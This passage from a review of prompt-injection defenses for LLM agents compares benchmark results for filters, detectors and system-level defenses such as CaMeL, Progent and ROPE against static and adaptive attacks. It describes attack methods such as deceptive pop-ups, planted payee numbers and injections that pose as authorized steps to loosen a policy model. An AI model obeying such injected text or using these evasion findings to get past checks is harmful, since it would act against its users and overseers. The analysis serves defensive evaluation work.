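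If the pattern is real, a benchmark's mix of tasks is another fixed condition that affects how good a filter looks. PIGuard's overall rate of 28.0% comes from a mix in which 6% of cases leave the action open. If half of a company's requests left the action open, the overall rate would be about 40%, assuming the success rate for each type of request stayed the same.

### Defenses on a model that already resists

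The static attack succeeded on undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in only one of 389 cases (0.3%), so defenses had almost nothing to prevent, as with GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr's group. All ten defenses had a static ASR of 2.8% or less, and most scored zero. Spotlighting, which barely helped GPT-4o-mini, had the same perfect score as PIGuard. The Protect AI Detector had the highest ASR at 2.8%, which was worse than having no defense.

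AutoDojo only partly solves this problem. Its attacks succeeded in 1.8% of cases (about seven) on undefended Haiku and 0.8% (about three) with PIGuard. These counts are too small to rank defenses, but PIGuard clearly reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, from 70.2% to 47.4%. A test can show what a defense adds only if its attacker can beat the undefended model.

### New pop-ups and adapted pop-ups

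AutoDojo compares new texts with one old message. Unlike that message, the new texts are unfamiliar to the defense, and the program has adapted them to it. The AdaptiveVPI benchmark makes it possible to separate the effects of these two differences.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) studies pop-ups that mislead web agents. (This is not the group that built Chameleon.) The pop-ups in an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, openly state the malicious task. The new ones look like ordinary notices asking the agent to confirm that it is human, sign in again or allow notifications. Clicking the button starts a download or opens an attacker's sign-in or permission page, but the destination appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot.

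Ten websites, six pop-ups and three destinations give 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. Browser-use agents receive a screenshot and a list of the page's clickable elements, while computer-use agents receive only the screenshot. Both ran on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the sign-in form or granted the permission before a defense raised an alarm.

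For the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defense and rewrote the pop-up's title, text and button label. It could also choose from a few backgrounds. After each try, it received the defense's output. It had at most ten tries per page, including the original pop-up. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times.

Four kinds of defense show the range of results. WARD is a trained detector, and the results here are for its larger version. SnapGuard checks the screenshot's visual statistics and looks for phrases that urge an action. DeAction compares each proposed action with the user's task. In-Context Defense adds worked examples of careful reasoning to the agent's prompt.

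| Defense | Agent | Older explicit pop-ups | New fixed pop-ups | New adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Browser-use | 35.1% | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD | Browser-use | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Browser-use | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| None | Computer-use | 82.7% | 92.0% | not tested |
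| WARD | Computer-use | 0.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 17.3% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Computer-use | 32.7% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Computer-use | 0.0% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

WARD stopped all the explicit pop-ups but almost none of the new ones, even though nobody had adapted the new ones to WARD. Adapting them added only about five points. A different static attack had already exposed the weakness, so an adaptive attack was hardly necessary.

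Across all the defenses, the average attack success rate on browser-use agents rose from about 81% with the fixed pop-ups to 92% with the adapted ones. SnapGuard accounts for more than half of that rise. On computer-use agents, the average rose from 78% to 92%, mostly because of SnapGuard, DeAction and In-Context Defense. The headline averages of about 92% are correct, but readers who compare them with the results for the explicit pop-ups will overestimate the effect of adaptation.

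Evasion does not explain all of even the small increases. Three of the detectors never raised an alarm on the fixed pages, so the attacker had nothing to evade. Adaptation still raised the success rate against these detectors by five to seven points on browser-use agents, presumably because the rewritten pop-ups persuaded the agent more often. An adaptive search against the undefended agent would have shown how much of each increase came from better persuasion.

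The explicit pop-ups are less comparable than they appear in the table. They were aimed at different goals, some of which took several steps. Undefended browser-use agents tried to obey them 98.8% of the time but completed the attacker's task only 35.1% of the time. For computer-use agents, the figures cover only the first click on 52 download pages. Neither difference can explain WARD's drop from catching every attack to catching almost none.

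The test also used a single stored screenshot for each background, with the pop-up on top, and one user task per website, which the attacker knew. A readable notice should survive a change of background better than Chameleon's pixel patterns, but SnapGuard's results may not hold. Almost all of its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and plain borders around the browser-use screenshots pushed most pages below the check's threshold. The optimizer could put a website screenshot behind the fake sign-in form, which may have been enough to pass the check. Neither 15.9% nor 80.6% therefore reliably shows how SnapGuard would perform on live pages.

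Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages. It then stopped every fixed attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for computer-use agents and from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser-use agents. The detector seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups. A detector that sees only the screenshot may have difficulty avoiding this, since a genuine request to sign in again can look exactly like a malicious one. The test covered only the fixed pages used in the retraining, so it gives no evidence that the retrained detector would withstand new ones.

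DeAction's protection had a similar cost. It raised an alarm in 43 of 60 browser-use runs on pages with no attack at all.

### 420 static cases and 40 adaptive ones

The AdaptiveVPI comparison at least showed the fixed and adapted pop-ups on the same pages. He, Wang and colleagues used different sets of cases for their static and adaptive scores in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Their defense, RETA, trains an agent to check before every tool call whether the call follows from the user's request. To motivate RETA, they tested seven existing defenses on AgentDojo. With the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average ASR was 21.7% for the strongest static attack on each defense and 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack.

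The static figure covers 420 cases. Because adaptive attacks are expensive, the adaptive figure covers only 40 of them. The researchers chose these 40 because at least one simple static attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. Any attack should succeed more often on such cases, so the selection may explain part of the 20-point increase.

That part could be large. PIGuard's worst static result was 5.7%, or 24 of the 420 cases. If all 24 were among the 40 chosen cases, the same static attack would have scored 60% on them, more than the 50% that the strongest adaptive attack reached. That much overlap is unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have settled the question with little extra work.

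Comparisons are fairer between defenses tested against the same attacks on the same cases. The table gives averages over five static and six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B.

| Defense | Static ASR, 420 cases | Adaptive ASR, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Comparing rates within each column avoids most of the problem. PIGuard cut the static ASR by nine tenths but did not lower the adaptive ASR. MetaSecAlign also cut the static rate by nine tenths, but it cut the adaptive rate by only about three fifths. Static tests did overrate these defenses, though the 20-point figure is a poor measure of how much.

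The same selection rule shows a weakness in the adaptive attacks. At least one of six stock attacks had already worked on each of the 40 cases, so choosing the right one for each case would have succeeded every time on the undefended model. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time. These attackers had small budgets, and the genetic search, usually the strongest, appears to have received a description of what it could observe but not of how the defense works.

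This makes RETA's score less impressive. He et al. report that every adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, with the genetic search highest at 7.5%. That is three of 40 cases, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 20% for that attack, and a better attack could succeed more often. RETA may well improve on the other defenses, since it did best under the same conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that it would resist an attacker like those in the 2025 re-evaluations.

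### New wording and repeated tries

PIArena is a software platform that lets testers combine attacks, defenses and datasets without rewriting them to fit each other. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the platform to test eight defenses on 13 datasets covering question answering, summarization, retrieval and code completion. The injected tasks were realistic, such as adding a phishing link or falsely telling the user that a subscription had expired.

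Its adaptive attack uses a small language model to rewrite the injected text in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. If every version fails, the attacker revises them, making the text less conspicuous if the defense detected it and more forceful if the target model didn't follow it.

The attack success rate rose most against PISanitizer, which removes suspected instructions before the model reads the text. A handwritten attack that combines several known tricks succeeded 4% of the time against it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 86%. The rate rose from 22% to 79% against PIGuard and from 25% to 92% against PromptGuard. It rose only from 7% to 21% against SecAlign++, another name for MetaSecAlign, but that defense lowered utility without attacks from 74% to 58%. Attention Tracker kept the rate at 1% by rejecting so much ordinary text that utility fell to 15%.

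These figures also combine the effect of adapting to the defense with the effect of extra attempts. The handwritten attack gets one attempt at each case, while the adaptive attack keeps trying until it succeeds or its budget runs out. Even with no defense to evade, the ASR rose from 72% to 99%. That 27-point increase is too small to explain a rise from 4% to 86%, but it matters for smaller differences.

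Geng and colleagues planted false answers in documents that a model was using to answer questions. The malicious text contained no instruction, and the attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defense and with PIGuard. Better filters may not solve this problem. AutoDojo's forged bill exploited the same weakness, because the agent had no way to check whether the bill was genuine.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, presented by Jain, Hartmann and Li at ICML 2026, describes a benchmark focused on repeated attempts. An attacking model pursues 21 scenarios for up to 15 rounds. It sees the defending model's earlier responses and can change its approach, but the defender treats each message as a new conversation. The attack success rate was 0–1% counting only the first message, and over 15 rounds it was 8.3–19.0%, depending on the defender.

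The increase shows that a single-message test would miss most of the danger, but it doesn't show how much the attacker learned. If every message had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 messages would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

Repetition alone could therefore produce a result in the middle of the reported range. A useful control would be 15 opening messages written without feedback.

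The choice of attacking model clearly mattered, since the pooled successes of three attackers included up to 2.4 times as many distinct attacks as the best attacker found alone. Defenders with similar overall scores also had different weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ASRs of 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The scenarios' rankings of the defenders had an agreement of only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a different choice of scenarios could easily change which defender ranked first.

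### Stacking several defenses

Companies often answer such results by using several defenses at once, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. This works well only if the defenses fail on different inputs. Suppose two layers let through shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same set of attacks, and their failures have a correlation of ρ. The share that gets past both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$$

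Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two layers' failures. If each layer misses 20% of attacks, 4% would get past both layers if the failures were independent, 12% if their correlation were 0.5, and 20% if it were 1, the same as with one layer.

Measuring ρ is harder when the attacker adapts. A tester who optimizes a new attack against each layer can learn which harmful requests succeed against both, but the attack texts differ, so one that gets past the first layer might fail against the second. Testing both layers on identical texts measures ρ as the formula defines it, but an attacker who faces the whole stack will write texts to get past both layers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three situations separately in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026).

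The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, and attacked it with the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The safeguards included a perplexity filter, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes that read the model's internal activations, and a version of SmoothLLM. When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, the same requests tended to succeed against different safeguards. But the results of two runs of one attack on the undefended model also had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier than others. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the safeguards share weaknesses or whether certain requests get past almost any safeguard.

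Five of the seven layers made no measurable difference against a genetic search, which recombines and mutates prompts built from fluent sentences. The search succeeded 74% of the time without a defense, 65% against the version of SmoothLLM, and 3% against the guard model. One of the probes had distinguished harmful from harmless requests well on ordinary prompts, with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attacks.

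A tester who stopped there would reasonably have relied on the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a different attack, in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, with a thirtieth of the search budget. The guard model let through 19%, about six times as much as before. Both attacks were adaptive, but writing new text for each defense did not expose the weakness until the method of writing it changed.

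Estimates based on the separate layers also made the full stack look better than it was. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the full stack than estimated. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%.

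## 2025 and 2026: defenses that limit what an agent can do

Filters and specially trained models are meant to keep an agent from following malicious text. System-level defenses restrict which actions the agent can take when that fails. In most of them, ordinary code makes the final decision, so rewording an injection should help an attacker much less. When researchers tested these defenses with new attacks, attack success rates mostly stayed low, but when they changed the tasks, utility fell for most of the defenses.

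### How the defenses work

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two language models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, which an interpreter runs. When a step needs something from outside text, such as a date from an email, the second model reads the text and returns the value. This model cannot call tools, so a malicious email can make it return a wrong date but not send anything.

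The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' labels against policies written for that setting. A policy might let the agent email a document only to people who are already allowed to read it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, so the agent itself needs no changes. The checkpoint has a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a user called alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

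A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent reads more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P'*. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A person or a preset rule must approve any change that would allow something the old policy blocked. Other changes need no approval.

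DRIFT, a 2025 agent defense unrelated to the robot attack of the same name, predicts from the request which steps the agent will take. A language model then judges any departure from that plan. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which has no fixed plan, a language model determines from the request which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as the payee of a transfer. Ordinary code records the origin of everything the agent reads and blocks any sensitive value that appears in no accepted source.

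### A bill with a planted account number

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has edited the file to include an instruction to change the user's password. CaMeL's first model writes the program before the agent reads the file, so the program has no step for changing the password. Progent blocks the call unless its rules allow password changes.

A subtler attacker replaces the account number on the bill. This fails if the user typed the right number in the request. CaMeL's program will use the typed number, Progent's rule can allow only that recipient, and ROPE can require the payee to appear in the request.

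If the user only wrote "pay the bill", the account number has to come from the file. CaMeL correctly labels the number as coming from the file, but the policy determines whether the payment goes through. Rejecting payees found in outside text stops the attack but also blocks payment of legitimate bills, while accepting the bill as a source allows payment to the attacker.

Under Progent, the result depends on the first policy. If that policy allows payments to anyone, the policy-writing model may read the bill and restrict payments to the account printed on it. This change only removes permissions, so it takes effect without approval and makes the attacker the only permitted payee. If the first policy allows no payments, permitting one requires approval, and the reviewer has to notice that the account number is wrong.

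In one of ROPE's tests, the user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. Nobody had tampered with the bill, but ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared nowhere else. A check on where a value came from cannot distinguish a genuine account number from a false one in the same document. It would need a second source, such as a list of saved payees.

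### Adaptive attacks on the four defenses

The AutoDojo benchmark tests all four defenses against an attacker that rewrites its injections over six rounds. Ma and colleagues report these attack success rates (ASRs) on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings.

| Defense | GPT-4o-mini, static | GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash, static | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
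| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |

No attack success rate rose above 9%, compared with 28.0% for PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT was the only defense whose rate more than doubled on both models. This fits its design, because DRIFT uses a language model to judge departures from the plan, and an attacker can manipulate that model too.

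These figures are again only lower bounds. The search saved money by attacking versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model than the versions in the final measurement. Another automated attack with the same budget did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT.

CaMeL's results are the most impressive. No attack succeeded against it in the banking or Slack settings on any of five models. The few successful attacks were all in the travel setting, where one attacker goal requires only that the agent recommend a certain hotel in its reply. Checks on tool calls can't prevent that, which probably explains most of the successes. But with CaMeL, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense, and an agent that fails most of its tasks gives an attacker fewer chances.

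AutoDojo shares authors with both DRIFT and ROPE, so it is an independent test only of CaMeL and Progent. In the ROPE paper, Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's attack on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, and found larger weaknesses. With Qwen3-235B as the agent's model, DRIFT's ASR rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. Progent's ASR exceeded 12% on two of the three models, while ROPE's hardly changed. Two of ROPE's designers had also worked on DRIFT, so harsh testing of a competitor does not fully explain DRIFT's poor result.

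ROPE's designers also tested attacks that spread the malicious goal over several emails, calendar entries and files. On Qwen3-235B, these attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time without a defense, 25.4% with DRIFT, 15.1% with Progent and never with ROPE. The attacks came from a published set that nobody had adapted to ROPE.

With the same agent model and the same stock attack on AgentDyn, ROPE's ASR is 0.3% in the ROPE paper and 2.1% in the AutoDojo paper, and the difference is unexplained. Both rates are low, but an outside test would help settle how close to zero ROPE's ASR is.

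### A small test of Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) targeted the part of Progent that is easiest to manipulate, the language model that updates Progent's policy. The injection presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorized. This was meant to make the model add the necessary tool to the list of allowed calls.

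AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on the undefended agent and 4.2% with Progent. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, within the range of about 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's designers had reported in their own adaptive tests.

This is weak evidence that Progent withstands adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the policies, and tried only one handmade attack. They did not optimize the attack or test it on the undefended agent. They acknowledge that it may have failed because its softer wording was less persuasive to the agent itself.

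The averages also hide how few successes there were. In AgentDojo's office setting, no attack worked even without a defense, which pulls down all three averages. In the other two, the published rates correspond to these counts over three runs:

| Setting | Attempts | Successes, no defense | Successes, Progent, stock attack | Successes, Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 216 | 41 | 4 | 8 |
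| Slack | 120 | 70 | 13 | 5 |

The adapted attack doubled the number of successes in banking and cut it by more than half in Slack, but the numbers are too small for either change to mean much. The three runs used the same tasks and attack text, with the model's random sampling turned off. Their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable, but it is little evidence of how other attacks would perform.

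Narisetty and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. They are still cautious about the result, and suggest testing optimized attacks and attacks that use only permitted tools next. AutoDojo is the stronger test of Progent because it searches for each injection and covers five models. Its attacker is still much weaker than those that broke the filters in 2025, which had large budgets and full knowledge.

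### Changing the tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, February 2026) varies the user's tasks and keeps the attack fixed. It argues that AgentDojo's tasks make it too easy for a defense to look usable. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, so a defense that fails all six loses at most about six percentage points of utility. AgentDojo's documents and web pages also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defense can ignore every instruction it finds there and lose almost no utility.

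Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks in three settings: shopping, managing code on GitHub, and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank might tell the agent to fetch a one-time code from the user's inbox before a transfer goes through. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 security cases. The attacker can use only places an outsider could plausibly reach, such as an advertisement on a web page.

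The AutoDojo tests used both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini and the same stock attack, so they show what the change of benchmark did.

| Defense | Utility, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDyn | Static ASR, AgentDojo | Static ASR, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 58.6% | 51.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 15.2% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 18.3% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
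| ROPE | 59.6% | 43.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

On AgentDojo, Progent seems to have almost no effect on how many tasks the agent completes. On AgentDyn, it prevents the agent from completing six in seven of the tasks it could otherwise do, and it lets through nearly twice the share of attacks that it does on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that the model that writes Progent's policies struggles to choose the right permissions when there are many tools, and that its mistakes accumulate over a long task until almost every useful tool is blocked. Stronger models helped somewhat, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the agent still completed only 25% of the tasks under Progent, compared with 52% without it.

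ROPE lost only 3.4 points on AgentDyn, less than it lost on AgentDojo. It is the only defense in the table that kept both a low ASR and most of the agent's utility, but its designers knew AgentDyn when they built ROPE, and some of them had helped create the benchmark.

CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't adapt to what the agent learns along the way. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn tests in their AutoDojo paper because it needs extensive policies written for each setting. Either problem could produce a zero on every model, so the result does not show how much of the failure is due to the design and how much to missing policies. CaMeL's ASR was also zero, but that isn't evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

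The new tasks also exposed a weakness in MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist injections. Its ASR rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on AgentDyn with the same kind of stock attack. The undefended GPT-4o agent had a lower ASR on AgentDyn (37.8%) than in AgentDojo's original tests (47.7%), so AgentDyn isn't simply easier for attackers. MetaSecAlign may have more trouble when it has to follow some outside instructions and ignore others. But Li and colleagues changed the tasks, the attacker's goals and the placement of the injections at once, so the cause is uncertain.

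AgentDyn is itself a fixed test. Its stock attack succeeds less than 1% of the time on undefended GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so with these models it measures little except utility. Li and colleagues accept this and present it mainly as a test of whether defenses are usable. They also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. This suits automatic testing, but it gives no credit to defenses that rely on user confirmation.

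### What the guarantees cover

Like the certified image defenses, system-level defenses can offer a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks the testers tried. ROPE allows a call to a tool *f* with arguments *x* only if

$$x_p \in \text{Adm}\big(\pi(f, p)\big) \quad \text{for every sensitive argument } p$$

where π*(f, p)* is the rule for that argument and Adm is the set of values the rule currently accepts. For arguments whose rule restricts the source, Ma and colleagues prove that no value found only in text an attacker could write will get through. They also prove that rewording untrusted text cannot change the decision about a given value.

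The proof holds only if the platform correctly reports where each text came from, the user's own records contain no planted values, and the list of sensitive tools and arguments is complete. Even then, an attacker may persuade the agent to pick the wrong trusted value.

A language model chooses the rules, and they also have to suit the task. ROPE's ASR on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini was 0.3% when Claude Opus 4.8 chose the rules and 5.8% when Gemini 3 Flash did, because Gemini relaxed far more of the default rules. Forbidding any relaxation brought the ASR to zero with every model tested, but utility was then only 15% to 18% with the cheaper models.

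Ma and colleagues examined all 51 stock attacks that succeeded against ROPE across both benchmarks. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, so there was no tool call to check. In 21, the agent sent malicious content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that the attacker could write. ROPE's guarantee doesn't cover any of these cases, so the attacks didn't violate it.

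Progent guarantees that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval, but not that the first policy is strict enough. In its main experiments, Progent reduced the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with Shi and colleagues approving every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Because the guarantee offers no protection when every expansion is approved, the 1.0% instead reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies and how rarely the stock attack misled it.

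CaMeL's checks do not cover side channels, where information leaks through a program's behavior instead of through the values it sends. If a program contacts a website only when a private number is above 100, the website's owner learns something about the number from the visit alone. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's own designers demonstrated two side-channel leaks, one of which relied on triggering an error.

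Every defense that tracks where data comes from also depends on correct trust labels. These systems usually trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in an attacker's text gives it the same authority as their own request.

### The defenders' reply on cost and usability

Some of the lost utility probably comes from weak models rather than the defenses themselves. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The loss of utility was much larger in the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, probably because small models struggle to write a correct program in advance. Better models won't help as much with tasks that nobody could plan in advance.

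Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so people would need to approve very little. The attack success rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. But hardly any AgentDojo task requires replanning. An agent that discovers what to do as it goes will need new permissions more often, and people who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. In the tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, and utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

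ROPE's designers argue that many of its refusals are easy to avoid. In runs without an attack, 215 of 411 tasks failed, but ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of those. Most of the other failures also occurred without a defense. In 83 of the 96, the necessary value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written, as with the electricity bill. The user could have typed the account number, or the electricity company could have signed the bill so that the platform could verify who wrote it. Typing the number makes the agent less convenient, and signed bills would need cooperation from companies that aren't involved in building the agent.

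## 2025 and 2026: how much effort the test attacker gets

The attackers that broke published defenses in 2025 could query a system hundreds of times, while AutoDojo's search stops after six rounds. Neither amount of effort is obviously right. Many researchers think only an informed attacker with ample resources tests a defense properly. Others object that such attackers are rare, so a test built around one reveals little about everyday risk.

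### Do real attackers work this hard?

The objectors' slogan, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", is the title of a 2023 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that looks for intrusions in network traffic. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients, and it is not designed to answer their queries. The paper cites Apruzzese's work for the view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. If so, most defenses against gradient attacks would require a lot of resources while providing little protection.

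Damianakis and Psounis (2026) point out in *AutoPI* that each failed attempt is also a chance for the attacker to get caught. Their test attacker knows the user's task and gets hundreds of attempts, and they warn that their results do not estimate the risk from ordinary attackers.

One reply is that attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes, keeps the best one and repeats. GCG does the same, except that it uses the gradient to choose which changes to try.

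Past attacks also reflect the defenses they faced. Attackers don't need to search for a message that works if a handwritten one succeeds, but a defense that stops handwritten messages gives them a reason to try methods that take more effort. They can spread that effort over many victims because, as Anthropic notes, one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If the agent is a commercial product, attackers can also test their attacks on their own accounts, where the victim never sees the failures. This argument is weaker for a company's internal agent, which outsiders cannot query.

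Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides separate how often attackers try hard from what happens when they do. If *w_b* is the share of attackers who give up after *b* tries, and *V_b* is the ASR of the best attack within that budget, then the success rate in everyday use is

$$\sum_b w_b\, V_b$$

The realism objection is about *w_b*, which no laboratory test can measure. A test can estimate *V_b*, but must do so for more than one value of *b*.

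### Success by number of attempts

The most quoted prompt injection figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, are attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to an adaptive coding test, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by Gray Swan. The coding results in Anthropic's system card, which describes how the company tested the model, are much lower.

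That benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), uses attacks that people wrote for a public contest. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. Their text is fixed, so the rise from 4.7% to 63.0% comes from extra attempts rather than from an attacker who learns.

If every try had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%$$

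The first is close to the measured rate, but the second is far above it, so the chance of success must vary widely between cases, as it did in CAISI's tests. A simple model with two kinds of case fits all three figures. Suppose 37% of cases resist every attack in the collection, and each try succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. The average success rate is then 4.7% after one try, and after ten it is

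$$0.63 \times \big(1 - 0.925^{10}\big) \approx 34\%$$

After a hundred tries, nearly all of the weak cases have failed, which gives 63%. Other distributions would also fit, but if tries within a case are independent, at least a quarter of the cases must have had a 2% or lower chance of failing on each try.

The 4.7% is therefore an average of two very different situations. In the weak cases, a persistent attacker almost always succeeds eventually, while in the others persistence achieves little, at least with these texts. The share of attackers who succeed also depends on how many of them persist. If 90% tried once, 9% tried ten times and 1% tried a hundred times, 7.9% would succeed overall, and the 10% who tried more than once would account for almost half of the successes.

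Anthropic's card also reports tests with Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human input. Extended thinking lets the model reason at length before it acts.

| Test | Opus 4.5, 1 attempt | Opus 4.5, 200 attempts | Sonnet 4.5, 1 attempt | Sonnet 4.5, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking, no safeguards | 0.3% | 10.0% | 17.7% | 70.0% |
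| Coding, standard thinking, no safeguards | 0.7% | 17.5% | 29.9% | 87.5% |
| Computer use, extended thinking, no safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, extended thinking, safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 92.9% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, no safeguards | 0.7% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 85.7% |
| Computer use, standard thinking, safeguards | 0.3% | 14.3% | 18.9% | 92.9% |

On Sonnet 4.5, the safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt by about a third, but the success rate after 200 attempts was no lower with them. A card reporting only the single-attempt figures would have made the safeguards look considerably more useful.

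The tests were also small. Every computer-use figure for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests there were 14 scenarios. If so, the rise from 85.7% to 92.9% with safeguards reflects a difference of one scenario, and the fall from 28.6% to 14.3% on Opus 4.5 reflects a difference of two.

In coding, too, risk was concentrated in a few scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.7% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken Opus 4.5 with standard thinking in about 75% of scenarios. Shade broke it in 17.5%, even though Shade could learn from failed attempts.

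### What the developers' figures count

To test its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. These rates don't measure how many environments the attacker eventually broke. If the model encountered all 100 attacks in each environment, a rate of 1.4% could mean that nearly every environment failed at least once or that a few failed many times.

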